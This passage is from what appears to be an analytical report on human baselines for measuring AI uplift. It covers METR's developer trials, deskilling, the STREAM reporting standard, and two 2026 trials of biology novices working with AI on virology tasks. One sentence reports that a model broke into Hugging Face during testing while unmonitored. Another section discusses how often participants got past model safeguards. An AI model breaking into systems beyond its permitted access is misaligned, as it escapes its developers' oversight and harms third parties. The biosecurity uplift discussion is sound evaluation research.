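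Google has a rule that partly deals with this. The company checks whether an updated model is materially more capable than the last version that went through a full assessment, which may not be the most recent version. If Google defined a material change as a 50% improvement, the third release in the table would trigger a new assessment, because it is 73% better than the starting point. Google doesn't specify a percentage, and it can skip the full assessment if it believes the improvement doesn't undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. But comparing updates with the last fully assessed version is a good idea that other developers could easily copy.

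### What a fixed date stops telling you

A fixed baseline detects this accumulation, but it becomes less informative once most models have passed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship model and two cheaper ones, and OpenAI treated all three as High for biological and chemical risks. Because the three share a rating, it can't help anyone decide which of them needs the most care.

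The 2024 baseline for AI research was still distinguishing between models. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, but GPT-6.2 Astra did four months later. Any reference point can become less useful once models pass it, and the remedy is to add a higher threshold. Moving the date forward would erase older gains from the record.

A baseline fixed to a past date also becomes less realistic over time. Somebody planning an attack in 2026 will not restrict themselves to the tools of 2021, so the 22-point uplift in the invented example does not describe a choice that anyone now faces. Paskov and colleagues warn that comparisons with outdated baselines may no longer reflect real conditions. This objection is strong when the decision is about a single release, but weaker when the question is how much more dangerous the world has become, because answering that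 requires an earlier point to compare with.

A past year is also hard to recreate. An evaluator could give a control group the best AI models of 2023 only if the companies that hosted them had kept working copies. Participants in 2026 would also have had three more years to learn how to prompt a chatbot, so they might get more out of GPT-4 than its first users did. A ban on generative AI is much simpler to enforce, and an evaluator who can't recreate 2023 could use that instead. This would tend to overstate uplift relative to 2023, because the control group would lose whatever help that year's models gave.

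### People who won't work without AI

Even the simple rule requires participants who are willing to follow it. METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, and its experience suggests that willing participants are becoming harder to find.

In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers did some of their work with AI tools and some without. Fortune reports that they expected AI to make them faster. Their tasks instead took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39%).

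METR began a second trial in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

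METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because people avoided the condition without AI. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the AI-free condition. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

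Holding tasks back can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and three take two hours each, so the ten tasks take 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31%. If the developer submits only the seven tasks on which AI helps least, the measured saving will be only 10%.

METR is considering several changes to its design:

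- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, should improve compliance.
- Fixed tasks that METR chooses would stop developers from holding back the ones they don't want to do unaided.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the same problem, but more people might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.
- Surveys and records of how developers already work would avoid banning AI, but people's estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable.

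Most uplift trials already use fixed tasks and assign each person to one condition, which avoids the bias from withheld tasks but not the bias in who volunteers. Experts who depend on AI every day are the least likely to accept a week without it, and may also be the ones a new model would help most. Evaluators should record how many people declined and why, and tell recruits about the possible AI ban before assigning them to groups. If people learn of the ban only afterwards, more of the control group will drop out, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

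A developer could also collect AI-free scores now for tasks it expects to use later. If 100 practitioners attempted a secret set of tasks in 2026, their scores could serve as a fixed baseline for years, even if nobody in 2029 will work without AI. Later participants might differ from the 2026 panel in training or motivation, so comparing the two groups would provide weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It would still be much better than asking people in 2029 to guess how they would have done without AI.

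### Whether reliance on AI lowers the baseline

People who agree to work without AI may be worse at it than they used to be. Suppose microbiologists could solve 40% of a set of problems in 2021, but only 34% without AI in 2026 because they are out of practice. If they solve 55% with a new model, a trial in 2026 would measure an uplift of 21 points. The true gain over what microbiologists could do in 2021 is 15 points.

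METR's trials don't test whether developers have lost skill at working without AI. A developer who refuses to work without it might still be able to. The change between the two trials could in principle include some loss of skill, because the estimated time saving grows whether people get faster with AI or slower without it. METR attributes the change to better tools and greater use of them, which probably explain most of it.

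Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI help, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also different from planning an experiment, so it would be unwise to apply the six-point fall to virologists.

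The effect could also go the other way. A scientist who has spent two years asking a chatbot about failed experiments may have learned enough from the answers to do better without it than before. An evaluator who has kept AI-free scores from an earlier year can check by giving the same tasks to a similar panel now. Without such scores, the evaluator can at least ask participants how often they use AI and let them practise for a day without it. Skill loss should matter less for novices, who have little skill in the field to lose, although they may have become worse at searching the web for themselves.

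### Measuring and reporting both

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between the two baselines. Three randomly assigned groups are enough to measure uplift against both of them: one without generative AI, one with the best AI already available, and one with the new model. In the invented example, their success rates are 10%, 28% and 30%, so:

total uplift = uplift already available + marginal uplift

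20 points = 18 points + 2 points

This shows that AI has made novices much more successful, and that the new model is responsible for little of the change. If the evaluator can run only two groups, the choice of comparison group should depend on the decision the evaluation will inform. A company checking whether a model has crossed a threshold defined against a fixed reference point needs the group without generative AI. If its models have already crossed that threshold and it is deciding whether one more release would matter, it needs the group with existing models.

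The following procedure would keep the results usable as time passes:

1. **Take the reference year from the threshold.** If the policy refers to 2021, state how the control condition differs from 2021, for example because participants could read newer papers.
2. **List the tools in both comparison groups.** "Existing AI" should include the name and version of each model, its settings, and whether its safeguards were on. The tests of availability and common use from the patent debate can help decide which models belong on the list.
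3. **Publish the success rate of every group.** Readers can then work out either kind of uplift for themselves.
4. **Keep the tasks and grading rules secret and unchanged.** A later team can't separate a change in people from a change in the test if both have altered.
5. **Decide before the trial what will make the results out of date.**

The last step gets the least attention in current policies. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as major new agents, and retests an existing model after a significant change such as releasing its weights. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first release and reviews its whole framework at least once a year. These rules respond mainly to changes in the company's own models. A comparison with people can also go out of date when a rival releases a better free chatbot or the profession learns to use AI well. One researcher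 interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected even the same participants to perform differently after six months.

Repeating a trial is expensive, because each repetition needs new participants. A cheaper approach is to rerun an automated test on the leading public models every few months, and to repeat the human trial only when something important has changed. An evaluator could set three triggers:

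- A public model outscores the "existing AI" from the trial by an amount fixed in advance. The marginal comparison is then out of date.
- The developer's newest model has improved by a fixed amount, such as 50%, since the last human trial. Measuring from the last trial instead of the last release prevents small steps from escaping notice.
- A year has passed. This catches changes in people's skill that no test of a model would reveal.

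The deadline is needed because the other two triggers depend on somebody noticing that a model has improved. OpenAI's rules apply to models with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, so applying them requires a good guess about what a model can do before anyone has fully tested it. Such guesses can be wrong. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

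## Checking published comparisons: two novice trials in biology

Most people come across a human baseline only as a one-sentence summary, such as the claim that AI lets novices outperform experts. Two trials from February 2026 show how much such a summary can leave out. In one, novices with AI scored several times higher than novices without it, mostly on written questions. In the other, AI made no significant difference to the number of novices who completed a series of laboratory tasks. Participants in both trials used much the same AI models.

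### What a report should disclose

Researchers have complained for years about missing details in comparisons between people and machines. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) observed that some studies don't report how many people they tested or how expert those people were.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists several common faults in human baselines, citing a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues. Some reports describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Samples are often too small to give a stable figure, and people sometimes take a shortened version of the model's test. The remedies it cites include calculating the necessary sample size in advance, reporting comparable statistics for people and models, and giving people a good reason to try hard.

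STREAM is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological evaluations. Three of them apply when a report includes a human baseline:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number, field, and education or experience | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
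| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |

A report earns half a mark for meeting the minimum on a criterion. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise an evaluation only if its report gets full marks on all 28 criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The developers gave many of the details inconsistently and left a few out of all three reports.

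STREAM grades the description of an evaluation, not the evaluation itself. A developer could get full marks for a baseline of three unmotivated students if it described them honestly, although readers would then know to ignore the result. The baseline criteria also have a real gap, because they don't cover when people took the test.

McCaslin and colleagues designed the criteria for tests of models, but they also interviewed people who had run uplift studies and offer preliminary advice on reporting them. A report should explain how the study defined a novice, what effects it had enough participants to detect, and how it discouraged cheating. It should also describe participants' training in using AI and say whether the models' safeguards were on.

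### The people behind the Scale AI and SecureBio result

Zhang and colleagues, many of whom work at SecureBio or the AI data company Scale AI, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks. The study used two separate groups of people.

| | Written questions | Programming and long virology tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10, mostly from non-science backgrounds | 47, with science or engineering backgrounds and Python experience |
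| Assignment | Each person alternated between having AI and not having it | Each person worked in one randomly chosen condition |
| Workload | Many questions over two months | Usually one task each |
| Pay | $28 an hour | $50 an hour |

The total of 57 participants is therefore a poor guide to how many people contributed to any particular score. Every result on the six sets of written questions, including every comparison with experts, depends on the same ten people. Their degrees were in subjects such as English, film and psychology, though two had studied computing.

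Alternating the conditions lets each person serve as their own comparison, so a few unusually able people can't all end up in one group. But someone who learned a useful fact from a model on one question could still use it on the next, which they answered without AI. This would make the models look slightly less helpful than they were.

In the AI-free condition, participants searched with Google's "Web" filter, which hides AI summaries. The researchers' platform logged every use of its models but could not detect chatbot use elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues thought cheating unlikely because most of the people answering written questions were staff paid hourly to work in person, with no bonus for correct answers. Without a bonus, they also had less reason to try hard. Participants could stop when they felt they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly check, so discouraged people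 without AI may have given up early, which would make the models look more helpful than they were.

The researchers defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. One participant working without AI wrote afterwards about relying on "my past wet lab work". That may still count as little experience, but it shows that the definition can include people who have done lab work. Some participants had also evaluated language models or practised writing prompts, which probably helped them get more out of AI than a typical beginner would.

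### Two headline figures

The best-known result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The body of the paper gives this interval for an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues also report that, after statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. That is roughly three and a half times as many correct answers, and about four times the odds of a correct answer. If unassisted accuracy was 5%, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to 2.4 to 5.3 times as many correct answers. The gain is still large, but fewer than one in five of the assisted answers were right.

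An overall average also hides how much the gain varied:

| Test | With AI | Without AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 77.8% | 16.7% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | 58.2% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

The virology test has the largest ratio in the table but a smaller difference than the pathogen test. On another ABC-Bench task, nobody scored at all, with or without AI.

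Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets on which novices with AI did no better. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the published paper on which the task was based, so participants had to interpret the paper but not find it. That is plausible, but the result could also be due to the researchers accidentally leaving out part of the human participants' instructions, which affected three of the ten marking criteria for the last part of the task.

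The other headline figure is that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers had an AI system search participants' written comments for complaints about refusals and safety filters, and it found them for 10.4% of the people who used AI. The other 89.6% did not mention a problem, which is weaker evidence than if they had said they had none. Some may never have triggered a safeguard, because questions about a failed experiment often resemble routine laboratory ones. The result suggests that safeguards rarely got in the way of these tasks, but it does not measure how often people defeated them.

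### Did the novices really beat experts?

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the virology test, and 41.3% to 31.0% on the pathogen test. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. According to the paper's appendix, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question on these three tests. This does not affect the measured uplift, because novices had the same limit with and without AI. But the difference in limits weakens the claim that AI made novices better than experts, since some of the novices' lead could have come from the extra time.

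The experts would not have needed to improve much with more time to match the novices. They got 77.8% of the virology questions wrong, and correcting one in fourteen of those answers would have been enough. On the pathogen test, they would have had to correct about one in seven of their wrong answers. Novices without AI hardly improved as they spent longer on a question, but experts could probably make better use of extra time because they know what to look for.

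The study already contains the data for a fairer comparison. Participants entered their best answer so far every 30 minutes, so the researchers could compare the novices' answers after the first 30 minutes with the experts' final answers. If the novices were still ahead, the time limit would no longer be a serious objection.

The small sample is another reason for caution about the comparison with experts. Two novices worked on each of the 60 virology questions, so if one of each pair had AI, the assisted score comes from about 60 answers. Chance alone would then give that score a 95% interval of about 18% to 40%, which includes the experts' 22.2%. For the 40-question pathogen test, the same calculation gives 28% to 57%, which includes the experts' 31.0%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same ten people supplied all the answers and the experts' scores are uncertain too. The gap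 between novices with and without AI on these tests is much too large to attribute to chance.

The description of the experts is also thin by STREAM's standard. When Zhang and colleagues explain how they tested the experts, they report the time limit and the ban on using AI or consulting colleagues, but not how many experts took part or what qualified them. The virology score is almost identical to the average for SecureBio's 36 virologists, so it presumably comes from that panel, and readers can look up its members' experience. But McCaslin and colleagues want developers to repeat such details in their own reports even when someone else collected the baseline.

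The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline. On two tests of practical knowledge, ten novices with AI and up to 90 minutes per question scored about as well as, or better than, experts with the internet and up to 30 minutes. This matters for safety because it suggests more people can now get answers that once took specialist training. The evidence doesn't show that novices with AI outperform experts who also have AI.

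### When the model does better alone

The best model working alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25.3% for novices who had AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. A novice who had copied the model's answers would have done much better on both tests.

Participants could not know in advance which model would be best, so copying was harder than it sounds. On the pathogen test, the average model scored 41.1%, almost the same as the assisted novices. Novices also seem to have rejected good advice. About 83% of those who used AI described checking its output, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

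The measured uplift is therefore probably less than these models could have provided on a written test. A model's score alone on such a test is a reasonable guess at what novices might achieve with it once they had learned to use it well.

Deferring to the model works on a test when the model is right more often than the novice, but that doesn't mean novices should simply trust it, because deferring leaves them unable to spot its remaining mistakes. When novices with AI reported 100% confidence in an answer, they scored only about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for novices without AI. Such confident mistakes could matter more in a laboratory, where one could waste weeks of work, than on a test, where it loses a mark.

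Novices with AI did outscore the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, averaging 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for that is weak, because the study used only 18 of these questions and each answer could move the score by more than five percentage points. A few participants also found the exact questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early.

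### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices do laboratory work by hand, so participants could not simply copy an answer as they could on any written test. Their organisation, Active Site, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Many would therefore have known some biology, which makes them closer than Zhang's ten to the "basic technical background" in developers' thresholds.

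An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. They worked on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions or guidance. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and use equipment that nobody had taught them to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

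The control condition was unusually strict. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the participants' devices and on the network. It let people read online forums but not post, and barred them from studying the tasks at home. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to using AI occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four did not change the conclusions.

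The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Before random assignment, all participants took the same four-hour course on using AI. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues preregistered their main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

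| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.75 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |

The P-value is the chance of a gap at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and none of these results met that standard. Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group.

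The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of participants who reached a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

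One result did reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). This result deserves less weight than it might seem to, because the analysis leaves out people who dropped out and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. They also tested only for an improvement. A test for a difference in either direction would have given a P-value of about 0.05.

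Active Site lowered the target for virus production after the trial ended because it had given participants too little material to reach the original one. The researchers made this change before they knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen a target that favoured either group. The two groups also worked in separate rooms, which stopped them from sharing advice but meant that a problem with one room's equipment would have affected only one group. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of one person contaminating a shared work cabinet and ruining other people's samples.

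### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, while experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed them. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI.

The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance of detection would have been 73%. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but poor evidence against a doubling of the odds. A newspaper could accurately report that the trial found no significant benefit from AI, but not that it found AI to be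 useless.

The trial also had no group of trained scientists, so we can't tell from it whether 5% or 7% is far below a professional's success rate under the same conditions, although it presumably is. It also didn't measure the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which Active Site did for the participants. The participants attempted each task separately and never had to combine the tasks into one project. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do.

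### Why the two results differ

The age of the models does not explain the difference between the trials. Participants in both had access to OpenAI's o3 and models from the Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 families. If anything, the laboratory participants had slightly newer models, since they got GPT-5 in August 2025.

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the two papers report different measures. The laboratory trial's interval for a typical task ends at 2.62, which is a ratio of success rates. The interval for the written and programming tasks begins at 2.63, which is an odds ratio. Converted to a ratio of success rates, the 2.63 becomes about 2.4, so the intervals overlap.

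The difference between written and hands-on work probably explains much of the rest. Many practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that planning on paper is a good substitute for a realistic threat. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not.

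But the results by task are more complicated than AI helping with thinking and not with doing. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Assembling DNA, the task where AI gave no advantage in final success, involved a lot of desk work, such as analysing sequences and choosing the right materials. The models often got these wrong. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

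Time may matter as much as manual skill. Novices without AI had 90 minutes to make sense of an unfamiliar problem in the written study, but eight weeks in the laboratory to search, watch videos and learn from failed attempts. Suppose a task requires a sound plan, and half of the people who have one can carry it out. In 90 minutes, AI might raise the share of novices with a sound plan from 20% to 60%. Over eight weeks, that share might reach 80% with only the internet and 90% with AI. AI would then triple the number of sound plans in the short test, but raise completion of the long task only from 40% to 45%. This explanation fits the finding that AI saved six days on growing cells.

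Differences between the participants seem less important. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that experience of biology or of AI changed the effect of AI access on growing cells. Heavier use of the models, measured by the average amount of text per session, did not predict success at growing cells either. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show a model a failing culture, so more practice with the models might have increased the benefit.

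A trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same people a written test and a laboratory task on the same procedure, with the same models. If AI improved their written plans but not their laboratory results, the obstacle would be manual skill. If people without AI caught up on the written test after several weeks, time would be the better explanation.

The models' age matters more when applying either result to the end of 2026. On the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 17 points higher than o3. Hong and colleagues noted that newer systems built for biology already made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, a main weakness in their trial. Both studies are therefore evidence about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, and neither sets an upper limit on what novices could do with today's models.

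### A specification for a human baseline

Readers could spot many of the problems in these comparisons immediately if the main facts were on one page. STREAM includes an evaluation reporting template with blanks for the number of experts and their qualifications, recruitment, scores, time, tools and incentives. The specification below adds to this template the date, the groups without the new model, the model's score when working alone and when the baseline expires.

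This hypothetical study tests whether "Model M" helps novices work out from a written description why a harmless yeast culture has stopped growing.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether Model M needs a hands-on trial before release |
| Claim | Model M brings novices up to the level of an ordinary microbiologist on written cases |
| Human baseline | 60 practising microbiologists |
| Evidence of skill | Each solved a similar problem at work in the past year and supplied a record of it; 41 have doctorates; median experience is 7 years |
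| Recruitment | Email to members of two professional societies; 300 invited, 60 took part; 9 declined because of the AI ban; few senior scientists replied |
| Novices | 240 people with a science or engineering degree and no more than two weeks in a laboratory, in three random groups of 80 |
| Task | Ten cases each, chosen at random from a secret set of 40; same marking rules for people and models |
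| Time | Up to 60 minutes per case for everyone; microbiologists took a median of 24 |
| Tools | Web search with AI summaries hidden; no colleagues; generative AI only for the two novice groups assigned to it |
| Effort and supervision | Hourly pay plus a bonus for correct answers, in a supervised room |
| Date | 5 to 16 October 2026 |
| Baseline score | Mean 46% (95% interval 41% to 51%); median 44% |
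| Novices' mean scores | 12% without generative AI; 31% with Model K, the best public model; 36% with Model M |
| Model M alone | 52% |
| Uplift from Model M | 24 points over no generative AI (18 to 30); 5 points over Model K (−1 to 11) |
| Not tested | Laboratory skill, other organisms, microbiologists who use AI |
| Expiry | October 2027, or when a public model beats Model K by 10 points on these cases |

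The evaluators could report that Model M helped novices a great deal, but that novices using it still scored 10 points below microbiologists who had the same time and no AI. The claim in the second row therefore fails for now. Model M scored 52% on its own, so novices who learned to use it better might pass the microbiologists' 46% without any change to the model. For the decision in the first row, a hands-on trial looks worthwhile because nobody in this study handled a culture.
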